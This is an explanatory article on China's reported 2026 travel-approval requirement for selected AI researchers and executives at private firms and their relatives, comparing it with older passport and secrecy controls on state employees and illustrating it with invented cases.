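# China's travel approval requirement for leading AI staff at private firms

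## What was reported in May 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

Under China's reported travel approval requirement, selected founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese AI companies must get official permission before each trip abroad. No published text of the requirement has surfaced. Public knowledge of it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the news agency Bloomberg, which broke the story on 26 May 2026. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission.

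*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported in May that Chinese government agencies had begun restricting overseas travel by some AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg's sources, the restrictions applied to people who do advanced AI work and whom the state considers strategically important. They now needed approval from the "relevant authorities" before going overseas.

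Alibaba, based in the eastern city of Hangzhou, runs some of China's largest online marketplaces and a cloud-computing business, and it develops the Qwen family of AI models. DeepSeek, a far smaller company in the same city, grew out of a hedge fund. It became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American systems of the time at what looked like a fraction of the cost. Both companies have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their domestic rivals include ByteDance, Tencent and younger firms such as Moonshot AI, and none of these companies is a state-owned enterprise. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) quotes Bloomberg, in Ukrainian, as observing that much of China's AI elite rose to prominence after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly at technology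 giants or private start-ups. Travel controls designed for state employees would therefore not cover most of these people.

Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, points out that academics, public employees and executives at state-owned companies in China have faced passport holds for years, and identifies the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private business as new. Some AI staff previously only had to notify the authorities of a planned trip, but under the reported requirement they needed approval.

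Bloomberg's reporters interpreted the step as an escalation meant to protect Chinese technology and help the country catch up with the United States. That reading is plausible, but no ministry has publicly given a reason.

### The evidence for the requirement

Nearly all of the many articles about the requirement trace back to Bloomberg, whose sources asked for anonymity because the issue was sensitive. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply. On the same day, Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) briefly summarised the story and added that Reuters could not immediately verify it. News agencies routinely use that phrase to mean they had no confirmation of their own when they published, and it casts no particular doubt on Bloomberg's work. Nusca, a day later, and The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers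 to get permission* also relied on Bloomberg.

Some details changed as other outlets retold the story. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites the same Bloomberg report but describes researchers surrendering their passports to their employers, a detail found in neither the Reuters summary nor Nusca's. It also dates the controls at DeepSeek to 2026, although press reports of them go back to March 2025. By August, a stronger claim had appeared. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail article that a Chinese technology site reposted, says Beijing is "reportedly" preventing senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, and links to Reuters' coverage of the May story. Reuters had written only that they would need approval.

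No Chinese official appears to have confirmed or denied the requirement since. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, says "officials" aim to prevent technology from leaking abroad through core staff and their close relatives, but it names no official and cites no document. The passage is part of a retelling of Bloomberg's September story, so it is most likely a loose paraphrase of Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

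The September story adds some weight. *怕都跑去美國？*, another Newtalk article (黃, 2026), reports that several people told Bloomberg that government departments had recently been explaining wider restrictions to those affected. In InternetUA's fuller version, two sources said that departments had already told several specialists to get their relatives' trips approved in advance. If officials pass on the requirement person by person, that would explain why no text has come to light and would make the requirement hard to confirm from outside. Still, both stories come from one news organisation, and readers cannot tell whether the same people talked to it twice.

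It is unclear when the restrictions started. The May reports said the agencies "have begun" to impose them, while accounts that retold the story in September dated the curbs on AI staff to the beginning of 2026.

Order 841, a 19-article regulation on exit and entry from the State Council, China's cabinet, was published the same summer and is easy to mistake for the missing text. In a weekly brief, the advocacy group Human Rights in China reports that the order was announced on 31 July and took effect on 15 September (HRIC, 2026). Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) describes the order as providing for bans on leaving the country, including for people who break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. A ban on leaving is different from a duty to ask permission, but headlines about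 "travel curbs" tend to blur the difference.

### Five instruments, from advice to exit ban

Chinese authorities and employers have at least five ways to influence whether an AI researcher goes abroad. From roughly weakest to strongest, they are travel advice, a reporting duty, passport custody, an approval requirement and an exit ban. A hypothetical researcher, Lin, can illustrate the differences. She trains language models at a private company in Hangzhou, and a conference in Singapore has invited her to present a paper in three weeks.

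Travel advice is official guidance to avoid a destination, not a ban. In March 2025, according to The Decoder, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives against travelling to the United States because of concerns about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. That advice would not apply to Lin's trip to Singapore. If officials had given the same advice about Singapore, she could still buy a ticket, show her passport at the airport and leave. But she would have to consider how her employer might react, and whether an official who later handles a licence or subsidy for the company might remember the trip.

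Under a reporting duty, Lin must tell the authorities about the trip but does not need their consent. She or her company submits the dates, the destination and perhaps the name of the host. The authorities can then react, for example by calling her manager or asking what is on her slides. In practice, a duty to report can come close to a duty to ask permission if officials object often enough that people wait for a reply before leaving. The difference is that if officials do not reply, Lin may still travel under a reporting duty.

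Under passport custody, Lin's employer or a government office keeps her passport and releases it only for approved trips. She has to ask whoever holds it, quite possibly her own personnel department, and return it after the trip. If the company refuses, she stays in Hangzhou because she has no passport to show at the border, even though no authority has issued an order against her. The National Immigration Administration, which issues passports and runs border inspection, need not be involved.

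The May report concerned an approval requirement, under which Lin must apply to the authorities and may not leave until they agree. If they don't answer, she can't go. Three weeks may be too short, and an approval that arrives after the organisers have given her slot to someone else has the same effect as a refusal. The requirement applies to her whatever the destination or purpose, so she would need permission for a beach holiday as well as for the conference. 헤럴드경제's *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026), a Korean account of the September story, notes that even short trips count. A refusal covers only the trip she asked about, and she can apply again for the next one.

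Much about the requirement remains unknown, including details Lin would want to know. The accounts of Bloomberg's report do not identify the office that decides, a deadline for its answer or any route of appeal. Nor do they explain what happens to someone who travels without approval. Border officers might have a list of names, or enforcement might run entirely through the employer, which has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government. How tight the control is depends heavily on which is true, because a researcher who has her passport and is on no border list could physically leave the country.

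That possibility also shows why the ranking is only rough. Passport custody ranks below an approval requirement here because the holder may just be a cautious employer who returns the passport on request, but in a particular case custody can restrict travel more. The two are also easy to combine. If a company keeps Lin's passport in a safe until the authorities approve her trip, it is using custody to enforce the approval requirement.

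An exit ban is a decision by a competent authority that a named person may not leave China, and border officers enforce it. It would stop Lin even if she had an invitation, a visa and her employer's approval, and she may not learn of it until she reaches the inspection counter. The ban covers Singapore and every other destination until it expires or the authority lifts it, whereas a refused application does not rule out later trips. Chinese authorities have also used their power to stop people at the border in the AI industry. Nusca notes that they blocked the co-founders of Manus, an AI company founded in China and bought by the American group Meta, from leaving the country, and dates the official demand to undo the sale to April 2026.

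Nobody has reported anything so severe for most of the staff in Bloomberg's stories. According to 黃's summary, the September measures are not a general ban on travel by the people affected or their families. Someone in Lin's position may therefore still be able to go to Singapore if she requests approval early and receives it.

### Timeline

- March 2025: Press reports describe official advice to Chinese AI executives to avoid the United States.
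- March 2025: Press reports describe passport custody at DeepSeek.
- Early 2026: Travel curbs on AI staff at private firms begin, by the later of Bloomberg's two accounts.
- April 2026: Chinese officials demand that Meta undo its purchase of Manus.
- 26 May 2026: Bloomberg reports the approval requirement.
- 31 July 2026: The State Council publishes Order 841.
- 15 September 2026: Order 841 takes effect.
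- 28 September 2026: Bloomberg reports that some relatives need approval too.

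## Who needs approval: the people chosen in May and the relatives added in September

Lin, the invented researcher in Hangzhou, cannot tell from her job title whether she needs approval. She trains language models, which probably counts as the advanced AI work that Bloomberg Law described in May. An official judges whether she is also strategically important, and no agency has published its criteria.

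According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, officials assessed people by their impact on China's AI ambitions, not only by their employer or position in the company.

The people affected in May included start-up founders, researchers and AI executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*, an article on the German technology site heise online. Seniority alone probably doesn't explain this selection, because a researcher may manage nobody.

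According to heise online, it was unclear in May how far the measures reached into the industry. Tom's Hardware notes that there was no official guidance on which roles, expertise or seniority were covered. Alibaba and DeepSeek are examples, but no complete list of companies has appeared, and the accounts of Bloomberg's reporting don't give the number of people affected.

### A list of names or a rule for a job

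In September, Bloomberg's sources said Beijing planned to add people to a list over time. If they meant a literal list, the requirement applies to individuals Beijing selects rather than to everyone in a category of jobs.

A category rule might require everyone who leads the training of a large AI model to get approval before going abroad. Lin could read such a rule before accepting a promotion and decide whether the new post was worth the restriction. China has long tied travel controls to posts in this way for some state employees. With a list, an official decides about Lin individually, and she learns of the decision when somebody tells her. Until then, she can't tell whether officials have passed her over or haven't got to her yet.

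A category and a list of names also grow differently. To widen a category, an authority has to reword the rule, and the people newly covered can see the change if the text is public. It can add a name to a list with one decision and no announcement. 吳 relays the criticism that the absence of any standard gives officials a pretext for ever broader interpretations. That worry is fair, but a list can also cover fewer people. A rule for everyone who trains large models would include many engineers who know nothing a foreign competitor lacks, while officials working from a list could leave them out.

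Suppose Lin quits and joins a company that makes video games. A rule tied to her old post would normally stop applying to her, perhaps after a waiting period, but a list of names could still include her because she keeps the knowledge that made her important. Even then, enforcement might weaken. If her old employer passed on her applications or kept her passport, the games company would have to take over those tasks, and it might not know that it should. None of the published accounts covers what happens when someone changes jobs, or how a name comes off the list.

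Officials may well combine the two methods. They could ask each leading laboratory to name its chief scientists and then choose among them. Companies would then help decide who needs approval, and a cautious personnel department might submit too many names. This is conjecture, but it would fit both the mixed group that heise online describes and the list that the sources mention.

### Three invented cases

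Zhou is a 25-year-old engineer at a large AI company and manages nobody. She has found a way to stop long training runs from failing when thousands of Chinese-made chips work together, and only four colleagues understand the method. A rule based on seniority would not cover her, but the reported test could, because a competitor might save months by hiring her. But officials would need to know about the method to judge her important, and they would probably have to hear of it from her employer. Nobody has reported whether companies nominate their own staff.

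Zhou's case is harder to judge if the company publishes the method, as Chinese developers of open-weight models sometimes do, because she then no longer holds a secret. She may still be the person most likely to solve the next problem of that kind, which would matter to a government that wants to keep talent at home but not to one worried only about leaks. The reported phrase "strategically important" is broad enough to cover either concern.

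Gao is a vice-president at the same company and sells advertising. She outranks Zhou by several levels but does no advanced AI work, so the requirement as worded in May should not apply to her. However, she attends meetings about launch dates, chip orders and which engineers the company most needs to keep, and a recruiter in California would pay well for the names of those engineers. Officials could include her if they interpret "AI work" broadly, but it is unclear from the reports how broadly they interpret it.

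Peng founded a twelve-employee start-up that adapts another company's open-weight model to answer customer-service calls. Both Bloomberg reports mention founders, but the September report specifies prominent ones, and few people have heard of Peng. His company's small size alone would not keep him off the list, since a very small team can do important work. His reliance on another company's model probably would, at least for now. If a large American company offered to buy the start-up, officials might take a new interest in him, as they did in Manus after Meta bought it, and could add him to the list even if his work had not changed. This is an inference from the Manus case, and no source has described a founder being added in this way.

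### Spouses and children

The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Singapore newspaper's reprint of a Bloomberg story of 28 September, reports that direct relatives of certain AI and chip executives, such as spouses and children, now need approval from Beijing before going abroad, even for short trips. The sources said this applied where officials considered the executive's work "paramount to state security". Government agencies had recently begun telling prominent start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies in AI-related fields about the wider restrictions.

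That phrase sounds stricter than "strategically important," the one used in May, so the family rule may apply to only some of the people who already needed approval. But both phrases come from journalists, who may have been paraphrasing the same idea. The sources did not know whether the families of everyone already under restriction had to comply.

The wording leaves other gaps. In May the people affected included researchers, but the September passage on relatives mentions only executives, so Zhou might need approval for a trip her husband could take freely. The phrase "such as spouses and children" could also cover parents. The wording sets no age limit, so a thirty-year-old daughter with her own career might count, and it includes no provision for a spouse who holds a foreign passport. The plan to add "relevant individuals" to the list could refer to more executives, more relatives or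 both.

Sources differ on whom officials told about the change. InternetUA reports that departments informed several specialists, whereas *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома* (2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, says that several families received notices. If officials told only the specialist, an executive would have to explain the rule to an adult son in another city, who might already have booked a flight. It is unclear which of them would have to apply and which would be held responsible for an unapproved trip.

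Separately from Bloomberg's reporting, an executive at a well-known AI chip company on the Chinese mainland spoke to the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao Daily for *中國收緊AI人才出境管控* (2026). He said that he and others at his company who held state secrets had faced travel restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. He added that his wife and children could still travel, and that the children could apply as usual to study abroad.

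He is one anonymous person at one company, but his account suggests that the family rule did not reach every restricted chip executive in September, which Bloomberg's sources had left unclear. It also suggests that some chip executives came under travel controls well before 2026, through the older rules for people with access to secrets. Their appearance in the September story may therefore be less of an expansion than it looks, since the new part for them was the demand on their relatives.

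The rule could disrupt a family member's studies abroad. If officials extended it to this executive, a daughter at a university in Boston would not be affected during term, because the approval requirement applies when a person leaves China. But if she came home for the summer, she would need permission to go back, and a slow answer in August could make her miss a semester. Some students in her position might stop coming home, which the authorities are unlikely to want.

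No further widening of the requirement was known by early October 2026, and English-language news appears to have reported none since. The coverage also hasn't named anyone who needs approval or described a specific application that officials refused. The lack of known refusals is weak evidence of how officials decide, because an executive who was refused has good reason to keep quiet, and someone who expects a refusal may never apply.

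### Why officials would control a family's travel

A travel control on one person is weaker if that person's family can leave. For example, if the head of a chip-design company needs approval to travel but his family doesn't, his wife and daughter can move to Singapore. If he then applies to visit them for a week, officials must decide whether he will come back, and they no longer have the usual reason to expect it, which is that his family is waiting at home.

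If Wen's wife and daughter also need approval, officials can make sure that somebody stays behind whenever he travels. They also get early warning of the family's plans if, for example, someone applies for a long stay in Singapore. This could make officials more willing to let Wen attend a conference alone. It is not known whether they have used the requirement this way.

This reasoning could explain the rule, but it does not establish why officials adopted it. Bloomberg described the measures as designed to keep critical know-how and information from flowing to the United States, but that description is its own, and the industry ministry has not commented publicly on the extension. 吳 reports that outside observers guess the ostensible reason for including relatives is their personal safety, while the real one is to prevent whole families from fleeing. SecurityLab says only that the extension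 makes moving abroad harder for specialists with international careers.

A wish to keep families from emigrating explains the inclusion of relatives better than a fear of leaks does. Young children cannot pass on chip designs, and a spouse could send files to a foreign company without travelling. Preventing emigration would also explain why the rule covers short trips, since officials at the airport cannot easily tell a family leaving for good from one going on holiday. A concern for safety would fit these facts as well, because a foreign government could detain a relative, even on a weekend visit, to put pressure on an executive.

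The destinations the rule covers might help to tell the two motives apart. Officials who feared that travellers would be detained abroad would have reason to treat the United States differently from, say, Thailand, whereas a family that wanted to emigrate could catch an onward flight from almost anywhere. The accounts of Bloomberg's report mention no exempt countries, which slightly favours the emigration explanation. But they describe the rule in only a few sentences and could easily have left out an exemption.

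Many retellings also mention Manus. InternetUA quotes Bloomberg as writing that Chinese officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the company. But 黃 notes that there is no evidence that the Manus affair directly caused the restrictions on staff and their families. The sale may have increased officials' concern, but they may have planned the restrictions for other reasons.

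### Errors in the coverage

Several outlets made the requirement sound broader or harsher than Bloomberg's sources had described it, most often by misstating who is on the list. Tom's Hardware first says that China requires "people working in AI at private firms" to get approval, which would include Peng's twelve employees and every junior programmer at Alibaba. The article gives the selection test in its second paragraph. heise online is more careful and says from the start that the requirement applies to people who both work on advanced AI and are considered strategically important.

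The Next Web reports that the requirement includes surrendering passports, but the available accounts of Bloomberg's May story support only a duty to get approval. The same article gives no source for its figure of "several thousand researchers". It also calls the passport requirement an informal exit ban, which blurs the difference between an employer holding a passport and an authority issuing an order. That difference affects whom staff would ask for permission and where they would complain.

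Other outlets also present the requirement as a ban. The Slovenian computer magazine Monitor ran the headline *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* ("The top experts in artificial intelligence may not travel abroad"), but according to the article they need permission. Tom's Hardware uses "travel ban" for a measure that it has just described as an approval requirement.

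Accounts of the family rule tend to omit the word "certain". Monitor adds spouses and children to the restricted group without qualification, and 헤럴드경제 writes that China extended the rule to the immediate families of those who already needed approval. Bloomberg's sources had left open whether the rule covered all of those families. Another Korean summary, iNews24's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화* (2026), is only a few paragraphs long but still limits the rule to the relatives of some executives.

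吳 opens by wrongly presenting the family restrictions as a sign that the new exit and entry regulation, Order 841, is being applied ever more widely. Bloomberg treated the two as separate matters. A chip executive's wife who books a week in Thailand has not engaged in the illegal activities that ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) gives as grounds for a ban under the regulation. SecurityLab also points out that the published rules contain no separate category for the families of AI specialists, so officials were not simply restating the regulation when they spoke to those families in September.

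## How China already controlled travel by officials, state managers and holders of secrets

If Lin had taught at a public university instead of training models for a private company, she would probably have needed permission to go abroad well before 2026. State employers in China register staff with the police, keep their passports and approve each holiday abroad.

Under the 1994 implementing rules for China's old exit and entry law, any citizen who wanted to leave the country for private reasons had to give the police an opinion from their employer. Most people no longer need one. According to the National Immigration Administration's 2019 guide to travel permits for Hong Kong and Macau, an ordinary applicant provides a form, a photograph, an identity card and fingerprints. In most of the country, only soldiers and registered state employees must also provide a letter of consent from their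 employer.

### From registration to the return of the passport

In April 2026, a month before Bloomberg's first story, Zhejiang Normal University, a public university in the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, issued new staff rules on private travel. The rules are detailed enough to follow one person through the whole procedure. The example here is Shen, an invented computer scientist whom the university has just promoted to associate professor.

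When an employee is promoted to a post in a category covered by written rules, the personnel office adds her to a list and sends her details to the exit and entry department of the local police, which handles applications for the National Immigration Administration. The police then work from the names on the list. Under the 2019 travel rules of the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, a state research institute, each entry contains the person's name, sex, date of birth, identity number, registered residence, employer, post and supervising department.

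If Shen has no passport, she needs a definite travel plan before she can apply for one. She files a request online, her department checks it, and the personnel office issues a letter of consent for her to take to the police. The immigration administration's model letter has boxes for an ordinary passport and for the permits used to visit Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The employer ticks the documents it agrees to and crosses out the others. The letter expires after three months.

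She then has ten days to hand the new passport to the personnel office. If she already had one, the ten days run from the day she joined the list, so a promotion can force an academic to hand over a passport she has held for years. The university's middle managers hand theirs to the Party committee's organisation department, which oversees appointments. At the surveying academy, the clerks who keep the passports are not allowed to keep their own.

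If Shen wants to spend a week in Thailand, her application covers only that trip, and she needs new approval to change the dates, destination or transit stops. Her department reviews the request first. It then goes to the discipline inspection office, which investigates misconduct, and to the personnel office, which decides. A middle manager's request goes up to one of the university's leaders. For more senior people, the decision can be made outside the institution. Under Shanghai University of Electric Power's 2019 travel rules, the organisation department of the city's Party committee has authority over serving officials managed by the city.

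Zhejiang Normal University refuses travel requests from criminal suspects, people under disciplinary investigation, people still serving a sanction, and anyone the departments in charge consider unsuitable. It also refuses staff who have resigned or are arranging to leave. After they leave, the university has a month to take them off the list and return their passports.

If the trip is approved, Shen collects her passport. She must return it within ten days of the planned end of the trip, or early in the next term if the trip was in the vacation, even if she never went. She also uploads a screenshot of her border record from an immigration administration app, so the university can compare her actual journey with the approved one. The surveying academy also asks returning staff to report any attempt to recruit them. Punishments for breaking the rules range from a warning talk to formal Party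 or administrative sanctions. Under its June 2026 rules, Zhejiang Wanli University can stop accepting applications for a year from staff who fail to hand in their passports, if the case is serious.

None of this would allow Shen to attend a conference. Zhejiang Wanli University forbids staff to attend academic meetings on private trips, and Guangzhou University's 2024 notice on private travel generally rules out applications for that purpose. Work trips go through a separate system. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, a higher authority approves the task, an authorised department vets the traveller, and the traveller receives a special passport, which the employer or a higher office takes back after the trip.

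At the Beijing Institute of Technology, a leading engineering university, staff declare the following year's work trips at the end of each year, and the university caps the total. Under a guide that its computer science school issued in November 2025, anyone who needs to make an undeclared trip must take over a trip that a colleague has declared, and both must sign the form. A professor with three weeks' notice of a conference in Singapore, like Lin's, would first have to find a colleague willing to give up a trip.

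### Officials, academics and managers of state companies

The Shanghai university bases its list on a 2003 national rule about private travel by state employees. The immigration administration defines state employees as everyone who carries out public duties in government bodies, state companies, public institutions and similar organisations. The lists described here cover people because of their post, rank, professional title or access to secrets. Party membership alone is not enough, though the 2021 rules of Wenzhou Medical University's eye hospital include the secretaries of its Party branches.

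The rules for academics vary from place to place. The eye hospital and both Zhejiang universities register everyone with a title equivalent to associate professor or above, along with anyone selected for a government talent programme. Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics does the same. The four lists share so much wording that they are probably based on the same provincial instructions. The Shanghai university's list covers managers, people with access to secrets and holders of sensitive posts such as confidential secretaries, but has no category for professors. Its Party committee can add others at its discretion. A well-known AI professor in Hangzhou would therefore almost certainly be on a list, while one in Shanghai might not be.

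The finance university also traces its custody rule to a 2015 national campaign by the Party's central organisation department and the Ministry of Public Security against irregular private travel documents.

Managers of state companies follow much the same steps as Shen. The surveying academy registers the heads of the companies it controls. A manager who wants to travel fills in a form. The secrecy, discipline and personnel offices each give an opinion, and the academy leader responsible for the companies decides. Registered staff may normally make one private trip a year, or up to three if they have close family posted or studying abroad.

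The academy can impose this on a company only as its controlling shareholder. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, count managers of state-owned enterprises as public officials but add that the test is a person's actual position and functions. A programmer at a state telecoms company who manages nobody would not clearly qualify.

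An older Party rule on reporting personal matters also required officials from roughly deputy county chief upwards, and middle and senior managers at large state companies, to report their private passports, their private trips and whether a spouse or child had moved abroad. Song and Guan confirm that people with such reporting duties may still have to report a relative's emigration. Asking the relatives themselves to get permission, as Bloomberg's sources described in September, goes a good deal further than requiring officials to report on them.

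### Holders of state secrets

Article 45 of China's revised State Secrets Law requires people in classified posts to get approval from the "relevant departments" before they leave the country, in addition to whatever their employer requires. The rule covers all three categories of secret-holder in Article 43 (core, important and ordinary). The National People's Congress, China's legislature, revised the law in February 2024, and the new version took effect on 1 May that year. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) sets it beside the 2010 text.

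The same article requires the responsible body to refuse permission if it believes that a person's departure would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. The reason for the trip is not part of the test. Article 45 does not name the departments or set a deadline for their answer.

Article 37 of the 2010 law already contained the approval rule in the same words, though Zhang treated it as part of the revision in *China to tighten its state secrets law in biggest revision*, a South China Morning Post article on the draft. The revision did change the rules for people who have left classified posts. The 2010 law provided for a waiting period in which they could not take jobs in breach of the rules. Article 46 of the new law adds that they may not travel abroad in breach of the rules during that period, but does not specify how long it lasts. When the period ends,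 they must still keep the secrets, but Article 46 imposes no further limit on travel.

The revised Article 43 also entitles holders of secrets to benefits or compensation, under state rules, if secrecy requirements restrict their rights. The accounts of Bloomberg's stories mention no similar entitlement for AI staff.

Employers set procedures for applying the State Secrets Law. At Zhejiang Wanli University, the head of the secrecy committee decides on secret-holders' private trips. The surveying academy briefs secret-holders before departure and makes them sign a form that forbids travel to sensitive countries. It generally refuses private trips by core secret-holders. The State Council has since revised the law's implementing regulation. The revised version sets more detailed requirements for the time before, during and after a classified post, according to China Justice Observer's *China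 Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024).

A nuclear scientist's travel probably depends far more on these provisions than on academic rank. Anyone who designs weapons presumably holds a classified post, quite possibly a core one. If a mapping institute routinely refuses its core secret-holders permission to travel, a weapons laboratory is unlikely to be more lenient. A physicist who teaches reactor theory from published textbooks may have no classified access, and would then face only the university's ordinary rules. The law restricts people because they hold particular secrets that someone has already classified. Comparisons between AI researchers and nuclear scientists tend to overlook this.

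Zhejiang Wanli University must refuse a private trip by any registered staff member if leaving might harm the state or cause major losses to national interests. This test is close to the one in Article 45, but the university applies it to people Article 45 does not cover, such as an associate professor with no access to secrets. Of the older rules described here, this one is closest to the reported treatment of AI staff, who are selected according to how important officials think their work is.

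### The spread to teachers and bank staff

Local authorities have also been extending the controls to employees without senior rank or access to secrets. In October 2018, Radio Free Asia's *China Curbs Teachers' Overseas Travel, Recalls Passports 'Nationwide'* reported that teachers in Fujian, Shandong and Inner Mongolia had received notices telling them to get approval before any trip abroad. Teachers in Xiamen and Tai'an had to hand in their passports. Similar restrictions had existed for several years in Xinjiang and Tibet.

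A second wave of travel restrictions followed the pandemic. In July 2024, a bank employee in the southern province of Guangdong told the same broadcaster that everyone in banking had to apply at least ten working days before leaving the country (*China slaps travel restrictions on teachers, banking sector staff*, 2024). Some cities allowed one trip a year and others two.

That October the Financial Times published the account that drew the most attention abroad. According to the summary in Asia Business Daily's *Students influenced by Western ideology... China orders teachers to undergo passport checks*, the authorities had, since the start of 2024, extended controls on private travel to ordinary employees of schools, universities, local governments and state-owned companies. IBTimes UK's *China Demands Teachers Surrender Passports* names Sichuan, Hubei and Anhui among the provinces affected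 and describes the campaign as an extension of the 2003 rule, which had applied to middle- and high-ranking officials. In Firstpost's *Why China is asking school teachers to hand in their passports*, a primary school teacher in a large Sichuan city says all teachers and public employees had to hand in their passports and apply to the city's education bureau if they wanted to travel.

By August 2025 the New York Times was reporting similar controls on doctors. Business Today's *China's travel ban on teachers* (2025) reports that some public employees had surrendered their passports and others needed several layers of approval. A newly hired literature teacher in southern China learned from a staff chat group that her school was not allowing foreign holidays for the time being.

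Most of this comes from a handful of employees, many of them anonymous, and doesn't show that every teacher in China has had to hand over their passport. The universities' own documents also show travel controls, but milder ones. Since 2024, Guangzhou University has required all staff to file private trips online at least five days ahead, even to visa-free countries. At Zhejiang Normal University, staff who are not on the police list need their department's approval for each trip but keep their own passports. At least in these documents, the approval requirement covers more staff than the requirement to hand over passports.

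Concerns about corruption and about foreign influence on teachers reportedly motivated the campaign. These concerns do little to explain why officials turned to AI companies, but the campaign gave many local officials and personnel departments practice in collecting passports.

### Workplace approval and the border

Song and Guan distinguish employers' travel rules from legal exit restrictions, a distinction most news coverage misses. An employer's approval of travel and custody of passports are internal administration. If Shen still has her passport and goes to Thailand without asking, she has generally broken a workplace rule, and her employer can punish her. The same is true if she fails to return the passport. An exit restriction binds border officers only when a competent authority has formally imposed it under the law and notified the immigration authorities.

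So unless such an authority had acted, Shen could leave the country without the university's approval and face the consequences when she came home. An exit ban could still stop her even if the university had approved her trip.

Song and Guan are commercial lawyers writing for clients, and they describe how the law is meant to work. In practice, employers and the authorities are in contact. The police already have Shen's name from her registration. If she worked at Zhejiang Wanli University and left the country without approval, the university would inform the state security, disciplinary and police authorities. An internal matter can fairly quickly become a matter for the authorities, though closing the border to her would still take a separate decision.

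Secret-holders are harder to classify. A national law, not just a workplace rule, requires them to get approval, but Article 45 does not mention border officers. According to Song and Guan, a refusal would stop someone at the airport only if a competent authority had turned it into a formal restriction and passed it on.

### What a private company would have to replace

No source has reported that Lin now goes through the same steps as Shen. Bloomberg's phrase "relevant authorities" resembles the "relevant departments" of Article 45, but Chinese officials use such phrases so widely that the similarity is weak evidence. The following account is inferred from how the older system works.

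The first difficulty would be registering Lin. Shen is on the police list because she holds a certain kind of post in a public institution. Lin performs no public duties, and her company has no evident basis for registering her as a state employee. A government office would have to draw up its own list and decide whether to send it to the immigration administration. The list that Bloomberg's sources mentioned in September could be such a list.

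The letter of consent would be of little use because Lin probably already has a passport. The old system requires such people to hand in their passports, and the company's personnel department could collect them. It could also pass on applications, but it would be badly placed to decide whether to approve them. A university's discipline inspection office can check whether a colleague is under investigation, but a personnel manager at an AI company cannot easily judge how much Lin's absence would harm the country, and the company may want her at the conference. Someone in government would have to make that judgement, probably with technical advice.

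Private employers also have weaker means of punishment. Shen's university can impose an administrative sanction that follows her through a career in the public sector. Lin's company can dismiss her, but a competitor might then hire her. Officials would have to put pressure on the company instead, or ask a competent authority for an exit ban. The older system also requires different passports for holidays and work trips. Lin would use her ordinary passport for both, so a single approval requirement would have to cover both.

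Officials could avoid much of this by classifying some of the company's work and making Lin a secret-holder, like the chip executive who spoke to Sing Tao Daily. Private companies can do classified work in fields such as weapons research, for which Article 41 of the State Secrets Law requires a secrecy licence. Article 45 would then apply to Lin while she worked there and Article 46 after she left, which would also settle what happens when she changes jobs.

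Classifying their research as secret would burden most AI developers. Article 31 forbids connecting classified systems to the internet without approved protection, and Article 37 subjects the sharing of secrets with foreign employees or organisations to special state rules. A company that publishes open-weight models and sells cloud services abroad would have to separate its classified research from nearly all its other work. An unpublished approval requirement for selected people would avoid the need for this separation while still letting officials decide who travels.

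## The 2025 advice to avoid the United States and the duty to report trips

Around 1 March 2025, more than a year before Bloomberg's first story, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that Chinese authorities were telling top AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. Timsina (2025) summarised the story for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* and noted that neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office had immediately responded to requests for comment. No published text of this advice is known either.

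Officials discouraged executives at leading companies in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, from visiting the United States or its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. For someone like Lin, that would have ruled out most conferences in Vancouver or Paris. The summaries of the Journal's story don't identify who judged whether a trip was necessary, but if this was only advice, the company did.

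Officials in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang gave the guidance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. It is unclear whether they gave it by letter, by telephone or in meetings. News outlets disagreed about how forceful it was. GZERO Media (2025) called it a warning, while Newsmax (2025) first wrote that the government was "mandating" the change and later called it "firm guidance". All agreed that there was no outright ban.

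The Journal gave two examples of trips that did not happen. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, a meeting of political leaders and technology companies. Asia Business Daily attributes his decision to the official advice, but Timsina mentions it without giving a cause. DeepSeek had released R1 three weeks earlier, so Liang may have been busy. The other example is stronger evidence of official influence. In 2024 the founder of another major AI start-up, whom the Journal did not name, cancelled a trip to the United States on the authorities' instructions, even though there was no formal ban.

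### What officials reportedly feared

Officials worried that experts abroad would reveal confidential information about China's progress in AI. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* adds that they might do so inadvertently. The same article notes that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had said foreigners were still welcome at an AI summit in China that summer. Researchers could just as easily let information slip to foreign visitors in China, so this fear alone does not explain why officials focused on trips abroad.

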